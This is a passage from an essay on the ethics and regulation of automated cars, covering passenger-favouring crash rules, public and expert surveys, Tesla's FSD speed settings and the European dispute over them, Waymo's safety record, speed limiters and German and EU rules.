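Here *H* is the number of deaths with only human drivers, *F* the number with only passenger-favouring cars and *I* the number with only impartial ones. *q* is the share of people who adopt passenger-favouring cars, and *p* is the share who adopt impartial ones. In the example, *q* has to be above about 53%, so a small increase in sales is enough.

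The argument fails if automated cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. Suppose the country would have 800 deaths with only impartial cars and 900 with only partial ones. With the same adoption rates as before, the impartial rule leads to 900 deaths and the partial rule to 940. Even if everyone adopted partial cars, deaths would fall only to 900, the same number as under the impartial rule.

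It also weakens with time. If, in the first example, everyone would switch to passenger-favouring cars now but would take a year longer to accept impartial ones, the delay would lead to 760 more deaths. The impartial rule would then save 40 more lives a year, so it would make up the loss in 19 years and be better from then on. A government could start with a partial rule and tighten it later, but people who had bought cars on the promise of protection would have a reason to object.

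Feess and Muehlheusser find that as automated cars become safer, it may be best to favour their passengers either more or less. This may be because each new user of a safer car prevents more deaths, which makes attracting users more important. But safer cars are also easier to sell without a promise of special protection. How much the cars should favour passengers also depends on how much drivers care about other people and how reluctant they are to switch.

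In an extension of the model, favouring passengers has another benefit, because pedestrians and cyclists take more care when cars protect them less. That might reduce crashes, but it puts more of the burden on people outside the car, and it doesn't help a child too young to respond to the incentive.

The survey evidence for the argument is mixed. The Chinese participants would pay more for a car that protected its occupants, as the argument assumes. In the British and Japanese surveys, however, a law protecting occupants appealed to buyers no more than a law saving the most people, and in Japan a law protecting pedestrians appealed to them most. If those answers are a good guide, favouring passengers by law would give up impartiality without gaining any users.

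A government can also raise adoption in other ways, such as through the tax credits Bhargava and Berkey suggest. Robotaxi passengers don't have to buy the car, so a low fare may matter more to them than how the car would behave in a rare crash.

The same reasoning applies to everyday driving, since a car that takes a minute longer on every trip may lose customers to human-driven cars. Keeping those customers is worthwhile for safety, but it may not be for emissions or congestion, because people who find travel easier may travel more.

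### What specialists think

The people who build and regulate automated cars have not settled these questions either. For *All things equal* (2025), Milford, Malgir and colleagues interviewed 46 specialists, 33 of whom had direct experience of developing the vehicles, and asked them about two cases. In the first, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls in the car's path, and the car must either hit it, killing the car's occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed details, such as adding people or making someone younger, to see whether the specialists would change their minds.

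Thirteen kept their opinions in both cases, eight changed both, eight changed one, and eleven wavered without settling on a new answer. The other six avoided or rejected the question. One of them objected that the car "does not only have these two options" and should distribute risk instead.

Seventeen specialists appealed to saving more lives and ten to obeying the rules of the road, while only a few put the occupant first. Some gave practical reasons. One argued that a single person's movements are easier to predict than a group's, so steering towards the single person may be safer overall. Another considered which choice would look better for the company. The interviewers deliberately pressed people to reconsider, so the counts reflect how firmly the specialists held their views and are a poor guide to how common each view is in the industry.

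Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists about ordinary driving, including the commuter stuck behind a cyclist. The specialists gave 13 kinds of reasons that should guide a manoeuvre, which the researchers sorted into four levels, from moral norms down to moment-by-moment control. The specialists put safety first, and weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against each other and against the traffic rules. The researchers propose that a car may depart from a rule when obeying it strictly would undermine an important value, but only within limits and with good justification.

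Twelve of the 18 were academics, and the researchers found them through their professional networks and referrals. Such a group can identify considerations that a designer has missed, but it has no special authority to decide how long a commuter should wait.

### Workshops in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk

The British Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people from Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a rural community in Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. They questioned an expert, looked at accident statistics and discussed traffic scenarios, so they had more time to think than people answering an online survey.

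The main question was whether automated vehicles should have to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, the standard in British law. The share of those surveyed who thought this was a reasonable benchmark rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Many had first assumed the phrase meant an average driver, which they considered too low a standard. They accepted the benchmark after the organisers showed them a graph placing the careful and competent driver well above average.

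The change in opinion is therefore evidence that people will support a high standard once somebody explains it, but not that they understand the phrase without help. The study also had no comparison group that discussed the subject without seeing the graph.

Most of the drivers thought most British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did, and they described feeling unsafe in their own area. Rural drivers wanted an automated car that would cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it and would not frustrate others by being too cautious, while rural non-drivers wanted one that would follow the Highway Code very closely and break the law only to avoid an accident. Non-drivers in Stirling wanted automated cars to go more slowly than human drivers do.

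These disagreements about everyday trade-offs suggest that a survey of car buyers would miss the views of many people the cars put at risk. Some drivers in Leicester suggested adding "considerate" to the standard, to cover things like letting others out at junctions. That would bring the standard closer to a social goal, although the workshops were about safety and did not settle how much time a passenger should give up.

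Participants agreed much more about who should set the standard, and none suggested leaving it to private companies. When asked what evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose safety records from real use. People can trust a government to set limits without agreeing with every trade-off it makes.

### Slower, greener and longer trips

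Few researchers have asked passengers to accept a slower automated ride for other people's benefit. One of the closest studies is the representative German survey by Krügel and Uhl, who asked how automated cars should manoeuvre when each option carries some risk. Participants were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may be milder when people think about risks instead of certain deaths. That would help with decisions such as how much room to leave a cyclist, where the added danger to the passenger is usually small.

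Most research on longer trips concerns human drivers. Researchers use the term "social routing" for advice to take a route that is worse for the driver but better for traffic as a whole. *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum* describes a survey that offered travellers hypothetical routes on a real network. The routes added different amounts of travel time and reduced either congestion or emissions. Designers need this kind of survey to learn what share of people would accept each length of delay.

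Drivers do not always put speed first, even if they believe they do. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (2019) cites a web survey in which people said that the fastest route was their main consideration. When they chose a route home from work on a mock navigation screen, 49.1% picked the one that used the least fuel. This result is encouraging for greener routing, but saving fuel also saves the driver money. A robotaxi passenger would have the same incentive only if the company lowered the fare.

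How the organisers describe a scheme affects who joins it. In an experiment reported in *Give and take*, people who place great moral importance on caring for others were drawn to a routing scheme that involved sacrifices for other travellers. But Vosough and Roncoli, who study social routing in Amsterdam and Helsinki, point out that some schemes can shorten trips for participants as well as for everyone else, so sacrifice is not always necessary.

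*How do Royal Dutch Touring Club ANWB panellists feel about social routing systems?*, a paper from TU Delft, distinguishes altruism from loyalty, which is the discomfort of benefiting from a scheme without taking part. An altruistic passenger might accept a detour whatever other people do, while a loyal one needs to know that others are accepting detours too. A company could tell its passengers how many others accept detours, which would also address Gogoll and Müller's worry that people abandon a considerate setting when they see others taking advantage of it.

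Sharing a car may be a bigger environmental concession than accepting a different route. UKERC's *Investigating Public Views on (Shared) Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that research to date suggests most of the carbon savings from automated vehicles will come from sharing them, since one vehicle can then serve many people in a day. Few people in Britain now use car clubs and similar services. Cass, Brown and colleagues held eight workshops on private and shared vehicles in 2024, and UKERC's summary of their work reports that the public's priorities differ from those of policy-makers and developers. Adding a carbon term to a car's objective function may matter less than whether its passengers would give up owning a car.

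Findings about drivers may not apply to passengers, who could be more or less willing to accept a detour. A short delay matters less to someone who can read or sleep during it, but a robotaxi passenger who regrets agreeing to a detour cannot turn back as a driver could.

### What a hypothetical answer is worth

People lose nothing by saying that they would refuse a car, or that they would take a longer route for the good of the city. A better test compares their answers with their behaviour. *Travelers' compliance with social routing advice*, by Van Essen, Thomas and colleagues, combined hypothetical route choices with real ones to do this. Nobody can yet run the same test for cars that openly sacrifice their passengers, because none are on sale. How owners use existing controls gives some indirect evidence.

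Designers who look only at forced choices can also miss that some people want to treat groups equally. In the Moral Machine, an online project that collected nearly 40 million decisions about crashes, participants had to pick which group would die, and saving more lives was among the strongest preferences. But Takaguchi and colleagues report that when Bigman and Gray later offered people the option of treating the groups equally, about 40% took it.

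The scenarios also leave out uncertainty. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that the Moral Machine assumed a car could recognise everyone and predict who would live, both with complete certainty. Some later experiments, including those in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, vary the likelihood of injury to drivers and pedestrians, which is closer to what planning software calculates.

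Answers can also depend on whose perspective people take. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies with more than 12,000 decisions by people in the United States and Denmark. The researchers varied whether participants took the perspective of a passenger or someone else. Takaguchi and colleagues summarise the result as support for saving the most people in larger groups, with some influence from perspective. Perspective does not always make people selfish. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018), a German study of imagined driving dilemmas, found that participants were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves.

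The surveys are still useful. Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, argues that buyers care about crash dilemmas more than manufacturers tend to assume, so a company that ignores the subject may lose customers. But exact figures, such as a purchase score of 21 or a discount of £10,700, depend heavily on how the researchers asked the question.

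### Whether the majority should decide

Even a perfect survey of what most people want would leave open whether cars should do it. In the British sample, a majority wanted every car to save the most people, but a majority also wanted their own car to save its occupants when they pictured a young relative inside. Someone would still have to decide which of these majorities counts.

A good reason to prefer the answer people give as citizens is that choosing a rule for all cars forces them to consider being hit by one as well as riding in one. People choosing a car for a relative think mostly about that relative. Bhargava and Berkey's comparison with vaccination is similar, since a parent may want an exemption for their own child while supporting the rule for everyone else's.

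Citizens can also vote to put other people in danger. About two thirds of households in Leicester have a car. If car owners voted for faster driving past bus stops, they would get most of the time saved and pedestrians would bear much of the risk. Berkey's argument about fair shares of risk would apply to that vote as much as to a carmaker's decision.

Majorities also differ between countries. A car that saved pedestrians would suit most Japanese participants and few British ones. Makers could adapt this setting to each country, as they already adapt cars to local traffic laws. That is reasonable for disagreements about how much delay to accept, but harder to defend if a cyclist loses basic protection by crossing a border.

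*Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" approach, favoured by some researchers, that combines ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgement. Experts can point out when an opinion rests on a factual mistake, such as overestimating how safely people drive. But expertise alone cannot settle the remaining questions, since the specialists Milford and colleagues interviewed disagreed with each other and often changed their minds.

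A city could instead set a minimum safety standard to protect pedestrians and cyclists and let residents vote only on options that meet it, such as whether cars should wait five seconds or fifteen to let people cross.

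## Vehicles in use: speed settings, speed limiters and robotaxis

On every trip, driving faster saves the passenger time but makes other people less safe. On 2 km of streets with a 30 km/h limit, a car travelling at the limit takes four minutes, and one averaging 44 km/h takes about 2 minutes 44 seconds. At the $0.30 a minute used earlier for the school street, the faster car saves its passenger time worth about $0.38.

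If a child steps out 14 metres ahead and the car brakes firmly on a dry road after a one-second reaction, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops just short of the child, while one travelling at 44 km/h hits the child at about 40 km/h.

### From Sloth to Mad Max

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system despite its name, and it works on most kinds of road. The page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* in Tesla's owner's manual describes five speed profiles that American owners can choose from.

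| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, matching the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more lane changes still |

Sloth is the only profile defined by the speed limit. Tesla gives no maximum for the others, and the car sets its speed using the profile, the posted limit, the surrounding traffic, navigation data and records from other Teslas. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the steering-wheel button that used to set an exact margin in miles per hour now changes the profile, and more assertive profiles have higher top speeds. A driver who wants to go five miles an hour over the limit now has to choose a profile such as "Hurry" and let Tesla's software determine the exact speed.

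Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reports that Tesla introduced the Sloth speed setting in October 2025 and brought back Mad Max soon afterwards. Tesla has since made Sloth the default, but the car keeps whatever setting the driver picks instead, so changing it once removes the default permanently.

Tesla's speed settings are close to the dial that Himmelreich proposed for everyday driving. He wanted the people affected to have some say in the dial's limits, but Tesla alone decides how fast its cars may go in Mad Max mode.

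### Europe's argument over the margin

Tesla does not offer these profiles in Europe. Drivers there got two other functions, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026). "Contextual Max Speed" adjusts the car's speed to the traffic around it, and "Speed Offset" lets the driver set a margin above the legal limit. Drivers could set a margin of up to 50%, which allowed 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone and 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

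The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's software in April 2026, and other countries began to adopt its decision. The Swedish Transport Administration objected that month, arguing that letting automated systems routinely break speed limits "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits" of automation. It recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the feature. Officials in Denmark and Estonia held that the driver remains responsible for the car's speed. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, went further than Sweden. Its *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on governments to reject two speed functions.

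Tesla argues that a car should fit in with other traffic. In *Article 39*, its submission to European regulators, the company asked for an exemption that would let the car exceed the detected speed limit where surrounding traffic does. It supported the request with 708 randomly chosen moments from test drives in Europe. In 98% of the 680 moments left after excluding slow traffic, the car was going no faster than the median vehicle nearby.

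Tesla included only moments when the car was over the limit and had other vehicles around it, so those figures can't show how often the car speeds. But they do show that the standard Tesla had in mind was the behaviour of other drivers.

That standard has some merit on a motorway, where a car much slower than the rest may provoke risky overtaking. The case for it is much weaker on a residential street. A car that keeps to 30 on a narrow street also holds the drivers behind it to 30, much as the eco-driving cars in the simulations slowed the traffic behind them. This benefit is lost if the car matches the traffic instead.

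In November 2026, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut in the maximum speed offset from 50% to 10% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). The offset also returns to zero each time the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, 2026). Drivers must keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h (San Vicente, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*, 2026). Tesla also dropped the words "Full Self-Driving" in Europe and now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

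Germany had made the new name and the 10% cap its conditions for voting yes. Approval needs 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. Ten states had already approved the system for their own roads. The vote could come on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Sweden and Germany had therefore won a large concession before the vote, although a driver can still set the car to exceed the limit by up to 10%.

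### Three days in Belgium

A cap on the margin works only if the car identifies the speed limit correctly. In July 2026, the Belgian road-safety group johanna.be (no relation to the Johanna of the earlier example) drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 km over three days. It published the results in September as *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026).

In the Brussels region, the car exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested, and in those stretches it averaged 44 km/h. The group cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h. In 20 km/h residential zones, the car exceeded the limit in 42% of cases.

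The group's other observations suggest that the car averaged 44 because it was using the wrong speed limit, not because the driver had set the offset to 50%. The car often recognised the 30 sign but then displayed a limit of 50, so 44 would have been within the limit it was using. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the car displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the 30 zones.

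The two faults need different remedies. With Speed Offset, the driver decides to speed, and a regulator can cap or ban the setting. Nobody decides to misread a speed limit, and the new cap does not correct the error. If the car reads a 30 km/h limit as 50, a 10% cap still allows 55 km/h, which is 83% over the real limit. The error also makes human supervision less effective, because a supervisor who glances at the screen sees that the car appears to be within the law.

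The car had more trouble on Belgian cycle streets, where drivers may not overtake cyclists. It repeatedly tried to overtake them, and on several occasions the supervising driver had to stop it. Otherwise johanna.be found the car cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way to them. A car that is courteous to other road users may still not obey speed limits.

The test was small, and the group campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists. It found that the fault was common on the streets it chose, but its figures can't be used to estimate a rate for Europe. Tesla's larger tests don't clearly contradict those figures, because Tesla counted a pass whenever the safety driver had not found it necessary to intervene. In six other European cities, it recorded passes in 196 of 199 encounters with "living streets", low-speed zones where pedestrians have priority, and in 649 of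 652 with school zones. If a car does 26 km/h in a 20 km/h zone and the safety driver lets it, Tesla's test counts a pass, while johanna.be would have recorded a violation.

RDW replied that it would consider the report as part of its monitoring. A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved the software for Belgium, called FSD a learning system and said the driver "remains 100% responsible", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026).

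### American regulators and the question of who pays

The United States has no equivalent of RDW. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects afterwards. When Mad Max appeared in October 2025 and owners posted videos of it speeding, the agency said it was in contact with Tesla and that the human driver was fully responsible for obeying traffic law. The same month, it opened a wider investigation of FSD in about 2.9 million cars, mainly over running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road.

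In ETSC's *US Tesla Full Self-Driving probe should be a wake-up call for Europe*, Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, argues that systems like Full Self-Driving "blur the line between assistance and automation" and can mislead drivers into thinking the car is driving itself.

Tesla's robotaxis are a clearer case, because they have no supervising driver. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that these cars exceed the posted limit in active school zones, where a lower limit applies while children are arriving or leaving. The agency opened a review on 9 October. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 cars and lists no crashes or injuries. The petitioner's evidence is three links to videos. Anyone can file such a petition, and the agency has not decided whether this one justifies a full investigation, so the allegation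 is still unproven.

If the allegation is true, it will matter whether the cars failed to detect that the school zone was active or detected it and kept to the speed of the traffic. The Belgian car made the first kind of mistake. The second would be Tesla's choice for every car in the fleet, and no passenger could have asked for it or stopped it.

With FSD, the person in the driving seat pays the fine. That is fair when the driver has selected Mad Max, but less so when the screen has shown a limit of 50 in a 30 zone. It also gives Tesla little financial reason to correct the error. A robotaxi has no driver to fine. Texas, where Tesla launched its service, treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law. In California, a police officer who stopped a Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn in 2025 had nobody to ticket. Officers there have been able to send the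 company a notice only since July 2026.

### Intelligent speed assistance

When European governments argued over a feature that helps drivers speed, all new cars sold in the European Union already had to have intelligent speed assistance, which discourages speeding. The system, compulsory since July 2024, uses cameras, maps or both to find the current speed limit and responds when the driver exceeds it. The carmaker chooses the response, which can be a flashing symbol followed by a sound or a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or a gradual cut in engine power.

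A determined driver can still speed with any of these, because the law requires that drivers remain able to go faster than the system suggests. Pressing harder on the pedal overrides it. Drivers can also switch it off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car, so Europe's default lasts longer than Tesla's Sloth setting. Tesla's offset now also returns to zero at each start.

A driver with speed assistance is as free to do 33 in a 30 zone as a driver with Speed Offset, but has to keep pressing the pedal despite the car's warnings. With Speed Offset, the driver sets the margin once, and the car then exceeds every limit on the trip without further effort. If people speed partly through inattention or habit, that difference should affect how fast they drive.

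The best evidence on this point comes from British field trials that predate the law. In these trials, led by Carsten's group, around 80 people drove for several months in cars that held them to the limit unless they overrode the system. Lai and Carsten found in 2012 that speeding fell while the system was on, but that the drivers who overrode it most tended to be those whose safety would have benefited most from it. From the same trials, Lai, Carsten and Tate predicted that speed assistance could prevent up to 33% of accidents on urban roads and cut carbon dioxide emissions by up to 5.8% on roads with a 70 mph limit. These upper projections are for stricter systems than the one Europe adopted.

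New York City gave its employees less choice. From 2022 it fitted 50 municipal vehicles with limiters that prevented speeding except during a temporary override. The city reported that the vehicles kept to the limit 99% of the time and that hard braking fell by 36%. It has since extended the programme. City employees drive these vehicles on paid time, so they lose little from a slower trip, and an employer can require limiters that a carmaker would struggle to sell.

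Drivers seem more accepting of speed assistance than the complaints about beeping cars suggest. In a 2024 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, more than 60% of drivers said they would accept a warning when they exceeded the limit, and about half did not object to a car that restricted its own speed. These are stated preferences, so they have the same weaknesses as the surveys already described. Drivers would probably soon lose patience with warnings based on the wrong limit, so the sign-reading fault in Brussels is a problem for speed assistance as well as for Tesla.

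### A veto in California and limiters for the worst offenders

California nearly required something weaker. State senator Scott Wiener first proposed a device that would have stopped new cars from going more than 10 miles an hour over the limit. The bill the legislature passed in 2024 required only a single sound and visual signal when a car exceeded that speed, in all new cars from the 2030 model year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that vehicle standards are a federal matter and that a separate California rule could interfere with work NHTSA was already doing.

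Newsom's stated reasons for the veto concerned who should make the rule, so the veto is little evidence of whether drivers would have tolerated the signal. But the legislature clearly expected resistance, since it began with a speed limiter and settled for a single beep.

Other places have reserved real limiters for drivers who have already endangered others. The District of Columbia passed such a law in 2024. Virginia has let courts order the devices for some reckless drivers since July 2026, and Washington State will require them from 2029 for certain drivers who lost their licences for speeding. For these people, the limiter replaces a driving ban, so it gives them more freedom to drive.

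This approach addresses the weakness Lai and Carsten found by removing the override from the drivers most likely to use it. It is also easy to defend on Bhargava and Berkey's principle, because it imposes a modest burden to spare others a large risk. However, it does not affect the far greater number of drivers who regularly do 40 in a 30 zone and have never been caught.

### Passengers who cannot choose

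Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Its riders choose the destination, the temperature and the music, but they cannot choose a speed setting like Hurry or Mad Max. The company designs its cars to keep to the speed limit. In effect, every rider accepts one setting, imposed by a company rather than by law.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. To estimate the human crash rate, the researchers used police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same areas, and adjusted them to resemble the streets where Waymo operates. They counted every qualifying crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at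 fault.

Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark for the same distance, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. The reductions for people outside the car suggest that Waymo has not protected its passengers by making everyone else less safe.

The researchers worked for Waymo, which paid for the study. The study has some protection against bias because American companies must report such crashes to NHTSA and outsiders can check the list. The human figures are less reliable because many minor crashes never reach the police, and the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so it suits a comparison with today's traffic but is too lenient for judging whether Waymo matches a careful and competent driver. The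 study's 56.7 million miles are too few to compare death rates, since American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles driven.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of driving style. A Waymo car keeps to the speed limit, but it has sensors facing in all directions and no driver who might be drunk or looking at a phone. Nobody has published a trial in which the same cars drove faster for half the time, so it is unknown how much of their safety comes from patient driving.

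Cars with the same fixed driving style also make the same mistakes. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars that December. Unlike human drivers, the whole fleet could be corrected with one update, but every car had the same fault until the update worked.

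In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a primary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and estimated, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car should have been going more slowly, given the time and place. At 17 miles an hour the car was well within the law, but a speed limit doesn't settle how far below it a car should drive, and Waymo had made that choice for both its passenger and the child.

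### Slow rides and assertive cars

Waymo riders have put up with longer trips and higher fares. Until November 2025, the company kept public passengers off freeways, so a journey across the San Francisco Bay Area could take far longer than in an ordinary taxi. In spring 2025, the fare-comparison app Obi found average prices in San Francisco of $20.43 for Waymo, $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft.

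Many of these riders wanted privacy, a smooth ride or the novelty of a driverless car, so their willingness to pay doesn't show that they wanted to protect pedestrians. For them, careful driving is part of the product, as the smoother ride was for passengers in the wave-calming cars near Nashville. But it suggests that a company can sell a car that won't exceed the speed limit, at least to people who are free to work or look at a phone on the way.

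Some of the pressure for faster driving has come from other motorists, who were annoyed when early robotaxis hesitated at junctions and waited behind stopped vans. In 2025 Chris Ludwick, a director of product management at Waymo, said that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary for operating at scale in a city as busy as San Francisco. Riders and reporters noticed quicker starts and more forceful lane changes.

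Some of this may serve a social goal, since a car that blocks a lane delays everyone behind it. But a quicker turn mostly benefits people in vehicles, and may do so at the expense of people on foot. Waymo decided for itself how to weigh their interests, as Himmelreich feared a company would, and applied that decision to every street where its cars run.

### Tolerance and choice

There is little evidence that people refuse cars that limit their speed or drive cautiously. New York's drivers kept to the speeds their limiters set, riders paid extra for Waymo, and Europeans have continued to buy new cars with speed assistance. But each example has a weakness as evidence of consent. The New York drivers were at work. European buyers could not find a new car without the system, and could silence it in a few seconds. Anyone who disliked Waymo's driving could open another app, so the riders who stayed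 were those who tolerated it.

Tesla's customers may be unusual in the opposite direction, since people who want a fast car are more likely to buy one with a Mad Max setting. Their choices would still show what a default can achieve when drivers are free to change it, which no survey has measured. Tesla can see how many owners start on Sloth, how soon they switch from it, and whether they return to it near schools.

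Pedestrians and cyclists did not choose any of these products, and regulators hear from them mainly through groups like johanna.be or petitions like the one about school zones. Crash statistics include them only when a car hits them. A parent who stops letting a child walk to school because cars go by at 44 does not appear in any of the figures.

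## Rules that impose public goals on automated cars

Pedestrians and cyclists have little influence over what Tesla or Waymo sells, but they can vote for the governments that license the cars. Most of the rules these governments have written for automated driving systems concern safety, and several protect people outside the car at least as well as its passengers. Far fewer rules address emissions or congestion, and hardly any address which streets the cars use.

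### Germany's twenty rules

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed 14 people, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, to draw up ethical guidelines. The resulting Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules. Rule 9, on unavoidable crashes, forbids a car to distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, though under the rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

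These two parts of the rule seem to conflict, but one way to reconcile them is to separate a general policy from a choice between particular people. A maker could program every car to brake in whatever way causes the fewest injuries over millions of trips, because nobody knows in advance who will benefit, but it could not program a car to count the people ahead and steer towards the smaller group. This distinction is hard to maintain in software like Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, which adds up the risks to the particular people nearby every time it chooses a path.

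Rule 9 also protects bystanders from passengers. People who help create the risks of travel "must not sacrifice non-involved parties", so a car could not swerve into a pedestrian on the pavement to save its occupant. A cyclist's position is less clear, because cyclists in traffic also create some risk, though far less than cars do.

Other rules concern everyday driving and transport policy. Under Rule 5, cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Rule 6 calls a legal duty to use fully automated transport ethically questionable if it reduces people to parts of a network. This is an objection to bans like the one Bhargava and Berkey propose. Central control of all vehicles is also questionable under Rule 13 unless it can safely exclude total surveillance. A dispatcher that chose routes to minimise everyone's travel time would have to meet that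 condition, since it would need to know where everybody was going.

The commission included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and development, and the president of Germany's largest motoring club. It also included a bishop and the head of a consumer federation, but nobody from a pedestrians' or cyclists' organisation. The rules still favour people outside the car, so the commission's membership did not obviously bias them towards motorists. None of the 20 rules mentions emissions.

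The rules were only advice until Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving made some of them binding in 2021. Under the Act, a car's accident-avoidance system must aim to prevent and reduce harm, put human life above everything else, and weigh lives without regard to personal characteristics. The Act does not repeat the commission's sentence about uninvolved people, nor does it clearly forbid a car to compare how many people would be harmed.

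The permit matters more for everyday driving. A driverless car may operate only in an area that the authorities have approved, and they must involve the local authority concerned. The operating ordinance, reproduced on the traffic-law site Verkehrslexikon, lets the approving authorities add conditions at any time to ensure the car still meets the requirements. They must revoke the permit if a breach of those conditions could endanger people or the safe and smooth flow of traffic. If a car stops itself after a fault and becomes a hazard or an obstruction, the operator must remove it from the road immediately. A town that wanted to keep driverless cars away from a school could ask for the school's street to be left out of the approved area, but it would have to relate its request to the legal grounds for the permit.

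### Equal protection in Europe

In 2020 the European Commission published 20 recommendations from an expert group chaired by Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the American crash surveys. The group pointed out that pedestrians and cyclists face more danger on the road than they create. It recommended that automated cars behave differently around them where necessary, to give them the same level of protection as other road users.

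Protecting road users equally can require a car to treat them differently. Suppose that passing at a distance of one metre gives a motorist a one-in-ten-million chance of injury and a cyclist a five-in-ten-million chance. A car that leaves everyone one metre puts the cyclist at five times the motorist's risk. To make the risks equal by lowering the cyclist's, the car has to leave more room or wait, which delays its passengers.

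The group regarded traffic rules as a means to safety. Where obeying a rule would conflict with safety, it wanted regulators to consider changing the rule, letting the car break it, or leaving the decision to a human. It did not rank victims in crash dilemmas. It would accept a crash's outcome if that outcome followed from how the car distributed risk in ordinary driving, provided that this distribution improved safety and equality between groups of road users. Inspecting how a car distributes risk over thousands of trips is more practical than testing its choice in one imaginary crash. But the recommendations don't specify how much delay a given reduction in a cyclist's risk would justify.

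The European Commission issued binding rules two years later in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Like the German Act, they forbid weighting lives by personal characteristics. They also settle conflicts between passengers and people outside the car more directly than the Act does. The protection of human life outside the car "shall not be subordinated" to that of life inside it.

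This appears to rule out the egoistic settings on Contissa and colleagues' ethical knob but allow the impartial and altruistic ones. It therefore provides much of the legal requirement that Berkey wanted.

The same regulation balances passengers' comfort against danger to others in its limit on acceleration. Where no specific traffic rule applies, a vehicle designed for standing or unbelted passengers may not normally accelerate or brake at more than 2.4 metres per second squared. Braking from 30 km/h takes about 14 metres at that rate and about 6 metres with firm braking. The vehicle may exceed the limit in an emergency, for example to avoid hitting a child, even if this risks throwing its passengers about.

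These protections cover relatively few vehicles so far. The regulation applies to driverless vehicles in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and to cars that park themselves. Makers have relied on a scheme that exempts such vehicles from some ordinary requirements but limits registrations in the Union to 1,500 of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began lifting that limit for self-parking cars.

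Driver assistance comes under different rules. According to explanatory text published on EUR-Lex, when the driver initiates a manoeuvre, such a system only assists and does not ensure that the manoeuvre is legal. Even when the system initiates it, the driver remains responsible. That division of responsibility is partly why European regulators could argue about how far over the speed limit a Tesla driver may set the car to go.

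### The street the rules leave out

The European regulation covers what engineers call the dynamic driving task, which includes steering, braking, choosing a lane and deciding when to overtake. The definition of that task excludes "strategic functions", such as scheduling a trip and selecting its destination and waypoints. The regulation therefore controls how a car drives past the school but does little to control whether it takes that street.

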